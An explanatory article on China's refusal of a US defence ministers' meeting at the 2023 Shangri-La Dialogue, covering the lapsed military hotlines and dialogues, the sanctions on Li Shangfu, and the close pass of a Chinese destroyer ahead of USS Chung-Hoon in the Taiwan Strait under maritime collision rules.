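# The declined US–China defence ministers' meeting at the 2023 Shangri-La Dialogue

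## The forum and the state of US–China military contacts before June 2023

In late May 2023, China turned down a US request for Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin to meet Chinese Defence Minister Li Shangfu at the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual defence forum in Singapore. The two men shook hands and spoke briefly at the opening dinner on 2 June, but the Pentagon did not consider the exchange substantive, according to Michigan Public's *U.S.-China divide looms as Asia security summit begins in Singapore* (2023). The next day, while the forum continued, a Chinese destroyer passed 150 yards in front of the American destroyer USS Chung-Hoon in the Taiwan Strait.

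The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a research institute based in London, runs the Dialogue, which Singapore has hosted since 2002. According to Brookings' *America and China present dueling narratives at Shangri-La Dialogue* (2022), the 2022 session drew nearly 600 delegates from 59 countries, including defence ministers, diplomats, journalists and business people. Ministers give speeches in the open sessions and meet privately in between, and these private meetings are a large part of why they come. IISS lists "important bilateral talks" among the forum's purposes, in a description that Radio Free Asia's *No dialogue between US, China defense chiefs in Singapore* (2023) quoted. At the forum, a minister can meet a rival without the ceremony of an official visit, and neither government has to explain to its public why it invited the other.

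Austin's meeting with Li's predecessor, General Wei Fenghe, at the June 2022 forum shows how such meetings normally went. Wei had requested it earlier that week, according to *Austin Meets With Chinese Counterpart in Singapore*, by Jim Garamone of the Pentagon's news service. The meeting was scheduled for 30 minutes but lasted 56, according to Breaking Defense's *US-China defense leaders discuss Russia, Taiwan and crisis communications* (2022). They spent most of the time on Taiwan, and neither man changed his position. Austin also urged the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, to take a more active part in crisis communications, and a US official described Wei as "responsive to that". China cancelled most of those talks eight weeks later.

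An annual meeting cannot help manage incidents that occur at other times of the year. The two militaries had five standing arrangements for such incidents, at least formally.

### The channels on paper

The Defense Telephone Link, which dates from 2008, is the only one of the five that is a line in the ordinary sense. It carries secure voice and video calls between senior people, such as the US defense secretary and the Chinese minister, or the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of the PLA's Joint Staff Department. In 2015 the two sides negotiated an annex on using it in a crisis, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military-to-Military Relations* (2021). Under the annex, which the USC US-China Institute has published, the side that wants a call sends a written proposal with the names of both speakers, the reason and a preferred time. It should give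 48 hours' notice, though none is needed in a crisis. The other side should reply in writing within 24 hours, but the arrangement is voluntary, so it may refuse the call without breaching the annex.

In practice the link was slower than that. In *General Milley's Engagements with the People's Liberation Army Leaders*, a memorandum to Congress, General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote that each of his requests went through the defence attaché's office at the US embassy in Beijing to the PLA's Office for International Military Cooperation. Setting up a call took "days if not weeks", and he had no other means of communicating with the PLA. In October 2020 Chinese officials feared that the United States might stage a military crisis before its presidential election. The defence secretary told Milley on 22 October to contact his Chinese counterpart. The call took place eight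 days later, on 30 October, even though China was, by most accounts, glad to take it.

The *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* (U.S. Department of Defense and China's Ministry of National Defense, 1998), known as the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), provides for an annual meeting of two or three days. An admiral or general leads each delegation, and the two sides set the agenda by consensus. They can also hold special meetings on a specific concern if both want one. At the last session before the break, in December 2021, officers from US Indo-Pacific Command, which directs American forces in the region, met PLA navy and air force officers by video for three days to review recent safety-related events and the rules of behaviour for encounters at sea and in the air (U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, 2021). Officers could therefore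 use the MMCA to discuss a near collision some months after it happened, and perhaps to make another less likely.

The Defense Policy Coordination Talks, which began in 2006, are one level higher in policy and just as slow. They set the year's programme of military exchanges, and a deputy assistant secretary of defense represents the American side. In September 2021, Michael Chase held two days of talks by secure video link with Major General Huang Xueping, deputy director of the PLA's Office for International Military Cooperation, according to the Department of Defense's *Readout of U.S. - PRC Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2021). Under the 2015 annex, the two sides should use these talks once a year to review every call that either of them proposed over the telephone link, and the circumstances of each. If the talks lapse, the Pentagon loses its only opportunity to ask officially and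 in detail why its calls went unanswered.

Talks between theatre commanders would connect the officers nearest to the ships and aircraft. The PLA has five regional theatre commands, of which the Southern covers the South China Sea and the Eastern faces Taiwan. Their American counterpart is the head of Indo-Pacific Command, at the time Admiral John Aquilino. Any call between them would go over the Defense Telephone Link, with the same days of preparation. Before 2023 this channel was mostly an intention. Aquilino told Congress in April 2023 that he had asked to meet the Eastern and Southern commanders for his whole time in the job, which he took up in 2021, and that neither had accepted, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *China Shows 'Concerning Lack of Interest' in Talks, DOD Says* reported. (His successor did hold a video call with the Southern commander in September 2024, according to The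 Watch.)

The Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group is a forum for discussing how to communicate, not a hotline. Its forerunner, the Crisis Communications Working Group, first met by video on 28 and 29 October 2020, just before Milley's call. Staff from the defense secretary's office, the Joint Staff and Indo-Pacific Command met officers from the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, and from the Southern Theatre Command. They agreed that the two militaries needed mechanisms for timely communication in a crisis, as ANI's *US, China launch first crisis communications working group* (2020) reported from the Pentagon's release, but they did not create one.

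### How the contacts stopped

Both governments had a history of breaking off military ties in protest. The United States did so after the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989. China did so repeatedly afterwards, usually over American arms sales to Taiwan, though the Congressional Research Service judged in January 2021 that it had lately done so less often. The PLA did not attend the MMCA session in December 2020, and each side blamed the other. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command complained about the absence in *PLA a 'No-Show' for Operational Maritime and Aviation Safety Dialogue* (2020).

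The larger break came in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. On 5 August, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed eight steps in response in *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). The first three cancelled military contacts: the theatre commanders' talk, the Defense Policy Coordination Talks and the MMCA meetings. The China Aerospace Studies Institute's translation, *PRC actions in response to Speaker Pelosi's visit to Taiwan* (2022), describes the first item as a phone call between the commanders, so China probably cancelled a single conversation there rather than a series. A defence ministry spokesman, Senior Colonel Wu Qian, defended the measures in China Daily as "fully reasonable, appropriate and moderate" and a necessary warning.

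The list did not include the Defense Telephone Link or the crisis communications group. China never announced that it was closing the line, but that same month the PLA refused calls on it from both Austin and Milley and declined to convene the group, according to the Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2023). The PLA had already cancelled a planned call between Aquilino and the Southern commander in July, before Pelosi landed, according to the Pentagon's chronology. Either Beijing was reacting early to the plans for her trip, or the trip was not the only reason.

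For a few weeks in autumn 2022, the talks seemed as if they might resume. President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Bali on 14 November, and on 22 November Austin and Wei talked for an hour and a half at a regional defence meeting in Siem Reap, Cambodia. A US official told reporters that both sides had "agreed on the importance of restarting" specific mechanisms, according to W.G. Dunlop's *US, China defense chiefs meet in Cambodia* (2022). A Chinese ministry spokesman called the meeting a concrete step in carrying out what Xi and Biden had agreed, but the official Chinese statement quoted Wei as holding the American side responsible for the state of relations, according to Air Force Times' *US and Chinese defense chiefs meet in Cambodia* (2022). Austin and Wei did not meet again as ministers, and no mechanism restarted. In December the PLA refused another call from Milley. Late that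 month a Chinese fighter flew within 20 feet of an American reconnaissance plane over the South China Sea, and Austin's attempt to talk to his counterpart about it also failed, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a large Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Washington said the balloon was for surveillance, while Beijing said it was a civilian airship that had strayed. The Pentagon's spokesman, Brigadier General Pat Ryder, said in a statement that the Pentagon had asked for a secure call between Austin and Wei immediately after the shootdown (Philstar, *China refused call with Pentagon chief on day of balloon downing*, 2023). China refused. Five days later its defence ministry's spokesman, Tan Kefei, said that by insisting on force against a civilian craft the United States "did not create the due atmosphere" for dialogue (Mo,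 *China rejects US call for phone talks*, 2023).

According to the Department of Defense, by June 2023 China had that year declined two calls from Austin to Wei. It had also ignored Aquilino's requests to speak to three theatre commanders and proposals to hold the policy talks, the MMCA meetings and the working group. When news of the refused Singapore meeting broke, a senior US defence official told reporters that since 2021 China had declined or failed to respond to more than a dozen requests for meetings or calls between leaders, several requests for standing dialogues and nearly ten working-level engagements, CBS News (2023) reported. The Chinese foreign ministry answered that Washington should correct its "incorrect actions" and create the conditions for dialogue, Dawn (2023) reported. The ministry's complaints by then included the 2018 US sanctions on Li.

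The total is a Pentagon figure that combines refusals with unanswered requests and leaves out the requests China accepted. According to the department's annual report, China refused most senior contacts in 2022, but of those the report itemises, four took place (two meetings and two calls) and four calls did not. None of the recurring lower-level dialogues, which were meant to continue regardless of political tensions, took place in 2022.

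### Missing lines and unanswered ones

Most of the channels that failed in these months already existed. David Sedney, who negotiated the telephone link for the Pentagon, said in Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023) that Chinese staff picked up test calls and accepted American greetings on Chinese holidays, but that on sensitive matters they promised to check with their leaders and then nothing happened. When Chinese vessels surrounded a US surveillance ship in the South China Sea in March 2009, the phone "just rang", according to Kristen Gunness, then an adviser to the US Navy's chief of operations. The two militaries spoke about a day later.

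The two countries had no line on which an officer on duty could be reached at once and could say something of substance. Morris and Marcrum (2022) point out in *Another "Hotline" with China Isn't the Answer* that senior PLA officers may speak to a foreign military in a crisis only after the Communist Party's civilian leaders have approved what they will say. Adding another line would not have solved this, because the officers answering it would be under the same rule, and the United States cannot give them the authority to talk.

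This rule explains delay, but not China's refusal to take a call after the balloon incident, for which it gave a public reason. A system that was only slow would have produced a late call, as in 2009. US officials concluded that China was opening and closing the channels to reward or punish US behaviour. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) puts more weight on a Chinese suspicion that hotlines embolden the United States to operate close to China's coast by making the risks look manageable. The two explanations are compatible, and under either one Beijing had little reason to answer a call about something the United States had done.

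China did communicate with the US military when it had enough reason to. In October 2020, when it thought an American attack was possible, it took Milley's call. In April 2023, while the two militaries were otherwise out of contact, the PLA asked the US military for help getting Chinese diplomats out of the fighting in Khartoum, and the Pentagon sent it the evacuation routes.

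## The refused meeting and the two ministers' speeches

### The invitation and the answer

In early May 2023 the Pentagon invited Li to meet Austin, and it got no reply for several weeks. Beijing made its terms fairly clear on 22 May, when Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, said that Washington "should immediately lift sanctions" and create favourable conditions for dialogue, according to VOA's *State Department Clarifies*. Three days later Ely Ratner, the Pentagon's senior official for the region, complained in Washington that China still had not answered.

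China's refusal arrived overnight, and the Pentagon's spokesman, Pat Ryder, made it public on 29 May. AFP's *China declines meeting with US defense chief* (2023) quoted a senior US defence official who called it "just the latest in a litany of excuses". Lieutenant General He Lei, a former deputy head of the PLA's Academy of Military Science who travelled to Singapore with Li, used a blunter word than Ryder, saying in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese, US defence chiefs are in Singapore for Shangri-La Dialogue* that the PLA had "formally rejected" the request. He said he believed China had never before used the word "reject" in its military diplomacy with the United States. China had not answered many of the earlier requests.

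On 30 May a Reuters reporter asked Mao whether the sanctions were the reason. She replied that the United States "is clear about the reason" and should "immediately correct wrong practice", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's official English transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on May 30, 2023*. (The South China Morning Post's *China says US must 'correct its mistaken actions'* used the translation "mistaken actions".) When a Bloomberg reporter asked whether she was confirming that the sanctions were the cause, she gave nearly the same reply. She had named the sanctions eight days earlier, and the vaguer wording left Beijing free to keep refusing to meet even if Washington lifted them.

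The South China Morning Post reported that the two ministers sat at the same table at the opening dinner on 2 June, with Lawrence Wong, Singapore's acting prime minister, between them. Austin walked over to shake hands, USNI News reported, and the two had a brief exchange that the Pentagon did not consider substantive.

### What the sanctions did

The sanctions dated from 20 September 2018, when Li, then a general, was in charge of buying weapons as head of the Central Military Commission's Equipment Development Department. The Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act of 2017 (CAATSA) sets penalties for anyone, of any nationality, who knowingly makes a significant deal with Russia's defence or intelligence sectors. Rosoboronexport, Russia's main arms exporter, had sold China ten Su-35 combat aircraft, delivered in December 2017, and a first batch of equipment for the S-400 air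 defence system, delivered in 2018. The law firm Akin Gump (2018) noted that this was the first time the United States had used the provision against a third party.

Most of the penalties fell on the department, which lost access to US export licences. Li came under sanctions because he was its director. The U.S. State Department's *Notice of Department of State Sanctions Actions Pursuant To Section 231(a)* (2018) set out four measures against him personally:

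- a ban on foreign exchange transactions under US jurisdiction in which he has an interest
- a ban on transfers of credit or payments through financial institutions under US jurisdiction in which he has an interest
- a freeze on any property of his in the United States or in the hands of a US person
- denial of a visa, and exclusion from the United States

None of the four sanctions forbids American officials from talking to Li. The executive order that President Trump signed the same day to put such sanctions into effect prohibits giving a sanctioned person "funds, goods, or services", which does not cover a conversation between ministers in Singapore. US officials were therefore right that the law did not prevent a meeting. Austin could also have accepted an invitation to Beijing, but the entry ban meant that Li could not have paid a return visit to the Pentagon unless the US government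 set the ban aside.

President Biden gave confusing answers about the sanctions on 21 May, at a press conference in Hiroshima after a G7 summit. According to the White House transcript, *Remarks by President Biden in a Press Conference* (2023), a reporter asked whether he would consider easing some sanctions, such as those on China's defence minister, to improve relations. "No, I'm not going to ease the sanctions," Biden said. When the reporter raised the issue again and mentioned that Austin was trying to meet Li, Biden said, "That's under negotiation right now." He then explained that he had taken the first question to be about selling material to China's defence department, and added that "the answer to that is under discussion", without making clear what "that" was. The next day VOA asked the State Department's spokesman, Matthew Miller, whether the government was considering easing the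 sanctions on Li. "No, we are not," Miller said.

Within two days, Beijing heard that the sanctions would stay, then that they were negotiable, then again that they would stay. It declined the meeting a week later. Biden's answer may have encouraged Chinese officials to hold out for a concession, but they had asked for one before he spoke, and there is no public evidence that his remark changed their decision. Lifting the sanctions would also have hurt him politically at home. Bloomberg described his choice as either giving up military talks or looking soft on China as an election approached.

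### Austin on 3 June, Li on 4 June

Austin spoke on the Saturday morning. Most of his speech, *A Shared Vision for the Indo-Pacific* (2023), surveyed American alliances. He mentioned four new sites for US forces in the Philippines, an exercise there with more than 17,000 troops, the plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, and a request to Congress for $9.1 billion to strengthen the US military position in the region, 40 per cent more than the year before. Near the end, he turned to China's refusal to meet. He said that open lines of communication were essential, "especially between our defense and military leaders", and that the right time to talk was now. "Dialogue is not a reward. It is a necessity", he said, and a cordial handshake over dinner was "no substitute for a substantive engagement". He added that he was deeply concerned at China's unwillingness to engage more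 seriously on crisis management.

Lieutenant General Jing Jianfeng, deputy chief of China's Joint Staff Department, responded to Austin within hours. *China refutes US blame on difficult military exchanges* (Jiang, 2023), published in China Daily, reported that Jing told journalists in Singapore there was no reason to "stir up provocations and show muscles" while claiming to strengthen crisis management. His complaint fitted the speech, in which Austin described American military expansion around China at length before appealing to Chinese officers to answer the phone.

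Li spoke on the Sunday, in a session on "China's New Security Initiatives". It was his first address to an international audience since he became minister in March. The title referred to the Global Security Initiative, a set of principles put forward by President Xi Jinping. Li described it as a call for "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable security", according to Xinhua's *China's security initiative contributes to addressing global challenges* (2023). The Diplomat's *What Will China's New Security Initiatives Look Like* (2023) called the initiative "nebulous" and said observers had expected Li to add some detail. He offered four principles, which Xinhua's *Chinese defense minister elaborates on China's new security initiative* (2023) set out:

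- Mutual respect should prevail over bullying and hegemony.
- Fairness and justice should prevail over the law of the jungle.
- Countries should remove conflict through mutual trust and consultation.
- Openness and inclusiveness should prevent the region from splitting into blocs.

The principles are too general to settle how a navy should behave or which side should contact the other, but the speech's accusations were more specific. Li accused "some country" of resorting to unilateral sanctions, trying to bind others by a convention it had not itself joined (presumably the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea) and promoting "NATO-like" alliances in Asia. The audience could tell that he meant the United States. He Lei said afterwards that Li had deliberately not named the country, to keep open the possibility of a later meeting with Austin. The South China Morning Post's *Shangri-La Dialogue*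 observed that China, despite objecting to unilateral sanctions, had imposed unofficial trade embargoes on Australia, Canada, Lithuania, South Korea and Taiwan.

Li was milder when he named the United States. Mothership (2023) reported him as saying that a severe conflict between the two countries would be "an unbearable disaster for the world" and that he hoped to bring relations back to what Xi and Biden had agreed in Bali. On military contacts, he said that the two sides had "smooth communication channels at different levels, but we have our principles to communication", and that the most basic principle was mutual respect.

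The word "smooth" is hard to defend, because China had publicly cancelled three sets of military contacts the previous August and had not restored them. *US 'creates obstacles' for military exchanges* (Jiang, 2023) reported a similar claim by Tan Kefei, the defence ministry's spokesman, who said on 31 May that contacts "have not been interrupted". That is true in a narrow sense, since attachés still delivered messages and the PLA had asked for American help in Sudan in April. But no one had used those contacts to discuss safety at sea or to hold a conversation between ministers.

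Austin and Li agreed that a war would be a catastrophe but disagreed about how one might begin. Austin thought it could start through misunderstanding and miscalculation, so more talks would reduce the danger whatever else the two governments disagreed about. Li thought the danger came from American alliances and from American forces operating close to China. In his view, talks do little good while those forces stay there, and may do some harm.

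Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American policy institute, asked Austin what he would have told Li about American aims. She said Chinese officials were telling their foreign counterparts that the United States wanted to provoke China into using force against Taiwan, much as they had feared a manufactured crisis in October 2020. Austin rejected the premise and said he would repeat what he had told the Chinese the last time, that US policy had not changed. The meeting would therefore probably have contained nothing new on Taiwan, although a suspicious government may benefit from hearing a denial in private and being able to question it. It would have been more useful for restarting the lower-level talks, which ministers, unlike junior officials, can order. Austin and Wei had tried to restart them in Cambodia the previous November, but failed.

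### Whether talks need conditions

The Chinese case has two parts, one of which is about equality. Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials maintained Li would not be on an equal footing with Austin while the sanctions stood. Zuo Xiying, a professor of international relations at Renmin University in Beijing, told China Daily that asking for dialogue with a minister one has sanctioned was contrary to diplomatic protocol. He Lei said the sanctions were aimed at the whole PLA because they were meant to hold back its modernisation. By meeting Austin anyway, Li would have accepted that the United States may punish China's defence minister under US law, for a purchase that China considers legitimate, and still expect him to appear when invited. Some Americans saw merit in this argument. Stephen Roach of Yale Law School asked on Twitter how the United States could justify proposing a meeting with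 a minister it had sanctioned.

The other part concerns what crisis lines are for. Ali Wyne, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told Bloomberg that Beijing regards confidence-building measures as "a pretext for Washington to project greater military power into the Indo-Pacific". If hotlines do embolden American captains, Beijing benefits from uncertainty about whether anyone will answer, because it is one of the few things that might make the patrols more cautious. With a working line, Beijing would lose that uncertainty and get nothing in return. Li said much the same in Singapore, where he argued that the best way to prevent incidents was for foreign warships to stay away.

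American officials answered the first argument by saying that the sanctions concerned Li's money and travel and did not prevent him from doing official business with Austin. Austin's broader reply was that dialogue is not a reward. If each side talks only when it is content with the other's conduct, they will not be talking when an accident is most likely. The timing of Li's appointment also weakens the Chinese complaint. He had been under sanctions for four and a half years when China made him defence minister in March 2023. Beijing was entitled to choose whom it liked, but it knew that choosing him would raise this problem for any meeting with an American counterpart.

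The argument about patrols is harder to dismiss, because nobody can know how many there would have been with the lines open. But ten months of mostly unanswered calls had not stopped them, and shortly after Austin's speech an American destroyer and a Canadian frigate sailed through the Taiwan Strait. If China meant its silence to make the US Navy more careful, the silence was not working very well, and it left both sides without a quick way to talk when something went wrong.

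Li accepted the American reasoning when he met Japan's defence minister, Yasukazu Hamada, for about 40 minutes on 3 June. Hamada told him that candid discussion mattered precisely because the two countries had so many security concerns, and Li "expressed the same view", according to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Japan-China Defense Ministerial Meeting* (2023). Japan is a US ally and has a territorial dispute with China, so Li was evidently willing to talk to an adversary before their disagreements were settled, although Japan, unlike the United States, had not sanctioned him.

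Other governments in the region mostly cared more about getting the two sides to talk than about who was at fault. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, used the keynote speech on 2 June to support American efforts to establish "reliable and open channels of communication" with Beijing. He warned that without them, each government would assume the worst of the other. New Zealand's defence minister, Andrew Little, told Li in person that a small country needed the great powers to talk. Li proposed joint military exercises, which New Zealand declined as untimely, according to USNI News. Asialink's *All talk, no dialogue on Asian security* found the refusal to meet Austin unsurprising given the sanctions, but called China's opposition to wider defence diplomacy "inexcusable".

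China did not oppose all defence telephone lines. On 1 June, the day before the forum opened, it signed a memorandum with Singapore to work towards a secure line between their defence leaders, according to the Singapore Ministry of Defence's *China Defence Minister Makes Introductory Visit to Singapore* (2023). Li watched as an officer, Jing Jianfeng, signed for China. Two days later, Jing dismissed the American call for crisis communication. Singapore does not send destroyers through the Taiwan Strait, so a line to its ministry does not carry the risk that Beijing sees in a line to the United States.

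### Whether the sanctions caused the refusal

He Lei gave the most direct account of China's motive. On 2 June the South China Morning Post paraphrased him as saying that Washington's refusal to lift the sanctions was "one of the key reasons", but two days later, in its report on Li's speech, it said he had given the sanctions as the main reason. He was a member of the delegation, not its spokesman, and the official spokespeople avoided confirming either version. He also suggested that China wanted to choose the timing. China would talk "once it feels the timing is good", he said, and it was for the Chinese military to take the initiative, "not the Americans". China therefore might not have agreed to meet as soon as the sanctions were lifted.

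China did not need the US sanctions on Li to refuse a meeting, since it also refused contact under ministers who were not sanctioned. In February 2023, when Wei Fenghe was minister, it turned down Austin's call about the balloon. Admiral Dong Jun, who became minister in December 2023, declined to meet Austin at a gathering of defence ministers in Laos in November 2024, and Beijing blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. The sanctions on Li also do not explain why other channels were closed in June 2023. The theatre commanders whom Admiral Aquilino wanted to reach were not sanctioned, and the talks on maritime safety had lapsed months before Li took office.

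Yet the same record contains some evidence for the Chinese explanation. Wei met Austin twice in 2022 and Dong met him in Singapore in 2024, but Li never held a formal meeting with him. According to DW's *US, China seek guardrails as Taiwan tensions persist*, Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to reopen military contacts. Li had lost his post only three weeks earlier, and the removal of a sanctioned minister may have made the agreement easier. But relations were also improving that autumn ahead of a summit that both presidents wanted, and Li's tenure of a few months was too short to separate the two effects.

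Li's meeting with Henry Kissinger in Beijing in July 2023 shows only that the sanctions did not keep him from receiving a prominent American. China had objected to an official meeting on unequal terms, but Kissinger was a private citizen, long out of office. Meeting him conceded nothing to the government that had imposed the sanctions.

Civilian contacts between the two governments continued during the same weeks. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, held two days of talks with Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, in Vienna in May. Senior commerce officials met in Washington later that month. On 3 June, while the defence ministers were in Singapore, the State Department announced that Daniel Kritenbrink, its senior diplomat for East Asia, would leave for China the next day. Secretary of State Antony Blinken met Xi in Beijing on 19 June, Fortune (2023) reported. Beijing was therefore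 still talking to Washington but withholding military contact, which the Americans were requesting most insistently. It had been withholding military contact since before Li became minister.

China's objection to the sanctions was most likely sincere, and the sanctions alone would probably have been enough to prevent a formal meeting with Li. But China would probably have kept most of the military channels closed even without them. If Biden had lifted the sanctions in May, Austin might have got his meeting, but he would have had much less reason to expect the PLA to answer US calls afterwards.

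Li dropped out of public view at the end of August 2023, and on 24 October China's legislature removed him as defence minister without giving a reason. On 7 May 2026 a military court convicted him of accepting and offering bribes and sentenced him to death with a two-year reprieve, according to Xinhua's *Two former Chinese defense ministers handed death sentence with reprieve for graft* (2026). After the reprieve the sentence becomes life imprisonment without parole. Wei Fenghe, another former defence minister, received the same sentence that day for accepting bribes.

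## The close encounter between a Chinese destroyer and USS Chung-Hoon

On 3 June, the day Austin spoke in Singapore, USS Chung-Hoon and the Canadian frigate HMCS Montréal sailed north through the Taiwan Strait. They had been together in the South China Sea for nearly a week, and Chinese warships had followed the frigate several times. Journalists from the Canadian broadcaster Global News, who had been aboard Montréal since 25 May, watched the encounter from the platform beside the bridge.

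### The crossing at 150 yards

One of two Chinese warships nearby was a destroyer, hull number 132, which Foggo (2023), a retired US admiral, calls the Suzhou. It came up behind Chung-Hoon, sped up, passed it on the port (left) side and turned across its bow. Captain Paul Mountford, Montréal's commander, told Global News that as the Chinese ship changed course, its crew radioed the Americans to move or there would be a collision. The Americans asked the Chinese to stay clear. The destroyer crossed 150 yards ahead, and Chung-Hoon slowed. The Chinese ship later crossed Chung-Hoon's bow again, from right to left at 2,000 yards, and stayed ahead on the port side, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *USINDOPACOM Statement on Unsafe Maritime Interaction* (2023).

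The American and Canadian accounts differ on whether Chung-Hoon changed course. The US command said that the ship "maintained course and slowed to 10 kts". Global News, relying on Mountford, reported that it had to change course as well as slow down. The command had the ship's records, but it also had some interest in showing that an American captain had not turned aside for a Chinese one. Mountford was watching from another ship, from which a small turn would be hard to judge.

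Chinese officials did not dispute the distance. On the night of 3 June, Senior Colonel Shi Yi, spokesman for the PLA's Eastern Theatre Command, said its naval and air forces had tracked both ships throughout and handled the situation "lawfully and professionally", according to CGTN's *PLA stays vigilant on U.S., Canada warships passing through Taiwan Straits* (2023). He accused the two navies of hyping the voyage. Two days later, an AFP reporter cited a distance of less than 140 metres in a question to Wang Wenbin, a foreign ministry spokesman. Wang replied that the United States had "made provocations first" and China's actions were "completely justified, lawful, safe and professional", according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on June 5, 2023* (2023).

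"To come so close and not collide shows their professional ability," said He Lei, the retired PLA general in Li's delegation, in Michigan Public's *China and U.S. defense chiefs compete for influence in the Asia Pacific* (2023). His praise only makes sense if the Chinese crew meant to pass so close. Mountford also thought the close pass was deliberate, because the crew had announced the manoeuvre by radio before completing it.

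### How much time there was

At 10 knots, Chung-Hoon would have needed about 27 seconds to cover 150 yards (137 metres) and about six minutes to cover 2,000 yards. These figures leave out the movement of the Chinese destroyer, which was crossing the American ship's path and moving away. Chung-Hoon was also going faster before it slowed (at 15 knots, 150 yards takes about 18 seconds), while the gap was presumably wider when the Chinese ship began its turn. The actual time available may therefore have been longer or shorter, but the officers on the bridge had seconds or, at most, a few minutes.

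The bridge radio was the only channel fast enough, and it worked. Each crew told the other what it wanted, and neither seems to have misunderstood. Austin had warned that morning about misunderstanding and miscalculation, and the encounter fits the second better. The Chinese captain was counting on the Americans to slow down and on neither ship's engines or steering failing before they did.

No call between ministers could have taken place in time. Calls on the Defense Telephone Link had to be requested in writing, and arranging one usually took days. Austin and Li were both in Singapore on 3 June, but someone would first have had to tell them about the encounter. Canada's defence minister, Anita Anand, who was also there, learned of it only after she had finished taking part in the forum. Li would then have had to reach a ship's captain through a chain of command that does not run through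 him, because China's defence minister is mainly a diplomat and the Central Military Commission gives the PLA its orders.

In a conversation before the encounter, Austin could have asked Li to instruct Chinese captains to keep a minimum distance, and Li could have taken the request to the commission. Given what Li said the day after the encounter, he would probably have answered that the Americans should stay away. A line between ministers would have been more clearly useful after a collision, when each side would have needed to know whether the other was rescuing sailors or preparing to shoot, and whether more ships were on their way. In a speech on 4 June, published by Singapore's Ministry of Defence (2023), Singapore's defence minister, Ng Eng Hen, said that governments have to build such channels over time and that it is "too late to start or activate them only in moments of crisis".

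### The rules for two warships

Of the three sets of rules that applied, only the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea (COLREGs) are binding. Both countries are parties to them, and the U.S. Department of Defense and China's defence ministry recognised in their *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014) that the regulations cover naval ships.

Under Rule 13, a ship that overtakes another must keep out of its way until it is "finally past and clear", even if the angle between the two ships changes partway through. Even if the Chinese destroyer had been crossing rather than overtaking, it would still have had to stay clear, because Rule 15 requires a powered ship to give way to another crossing on its starboard (right) side, where Chung-Hoon was. Air Force Times reported that Bonnie Glaser told the forum the manoeuvre broke the regulations.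 The Chinese statements do not answer her legal claim.

Chung-Hoon at first had to hold its course and speed so that the other captain could predict its position. Once the Chinese ship was clearly not keeping away, Rule 17 allowed the Americans to act, and required them to if the Chinese ship could no longer prevent a collision by itself. Slowing down was therefore proper, and so was turning, if Mountford is right that Chung-Hoon turned.

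The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea closely fits this encounter. Navies from around the western Pacific approved it in April 2014 at Qingdao, with the PLA Navy as host. It "is not legally binding", according to U.S. Pacific Fleet's *Navy Leaders Agree to Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea* (2014), and gCaptain's *Pacific Accord on Maritime Code Could Help Prevent Conflicts* reported that a Chinese vice admiral, Xu Hongmeng, stressed at the time that it was voluntary. Under the code, reproduced in English and Japanese in *洋上での不慮の遭遇をした場合の行動基準(CUES) v1.0* (2019), captains should keep a safe separation "at all times", avoid hindering another navy's passage, and not try to pass ahead of ships in formation. They should preferably talk by radio, in English unless they agree otherwise.

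The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea sets no minimum distance between ships. Captains must judge a safe distance from the visibility, the traffic, both ships' manoeuvrability and several other factors. The code may also leave a loophole, because it defines an unplanned encounter as one in which ships meet "casually or unexpectedly", and that might not cover a destroyer sent to follow an American ship through the strait.

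The US–China rules of behaviour of November 2014 close that gap on paper. Foggo, who negotiated them for the US Navy, writes that they require military vessels to keep a safe distance whenever they meet. But The Diplomat's *US China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (2015) points out that the memorandum containing them is also non-binding. Foggo recalls his Chinese counterpart, Rear Admiral Li Ji, telling him over breakfast that they were there because any decision to go to war belonged to the two presidents, not to "men in the bridge of a ship". In 2023, Foggo thought the PLA was training its crews to ignore this.

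Poor training may not fully explain the encounter. Michael O'Hanlon, an American defence analyst, said in 2015 that the encounter code was only designed to avert accidents caused by "reckless or somewhat overly assertive navy captains", according to MarineLink. Admiral Samuel Paparo, then the nominee to lead Indo-Pacific Command, later said he believed that Chinese crews were following orders, having been "directed to be more aggressive" in the hope that American and allied forces would leave, the U.S. Naval Institute reported. This was his inference, and China's orders to its ships are secret. If he was right, better knowledge of the rules would not have changed what the destroyer did.

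Enforcement was up to the PLA in any case, because a warship is immune from the jurisdiction of every state but its own. The United States and the Soviet Union had handled such incidents better. Under their 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, each navy documented the other's unsafe manoeuvres, raised serious ones through an attaché and reviewed them at a closed annual meeting. The Naval Institute cites an American diplomat who recalled a Soviet admiral admitting that a pilot had broken the agreement and promising to punish him. The MMCA could have provided a similar meeting, but China had cancelled its sessions. The two governments instead argued over Chung-Hoon through press statements and a 30-second video, and a Chinese admiral seemed unlikely to admit fault under those conditions.

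### Li's answer and the status of the strait

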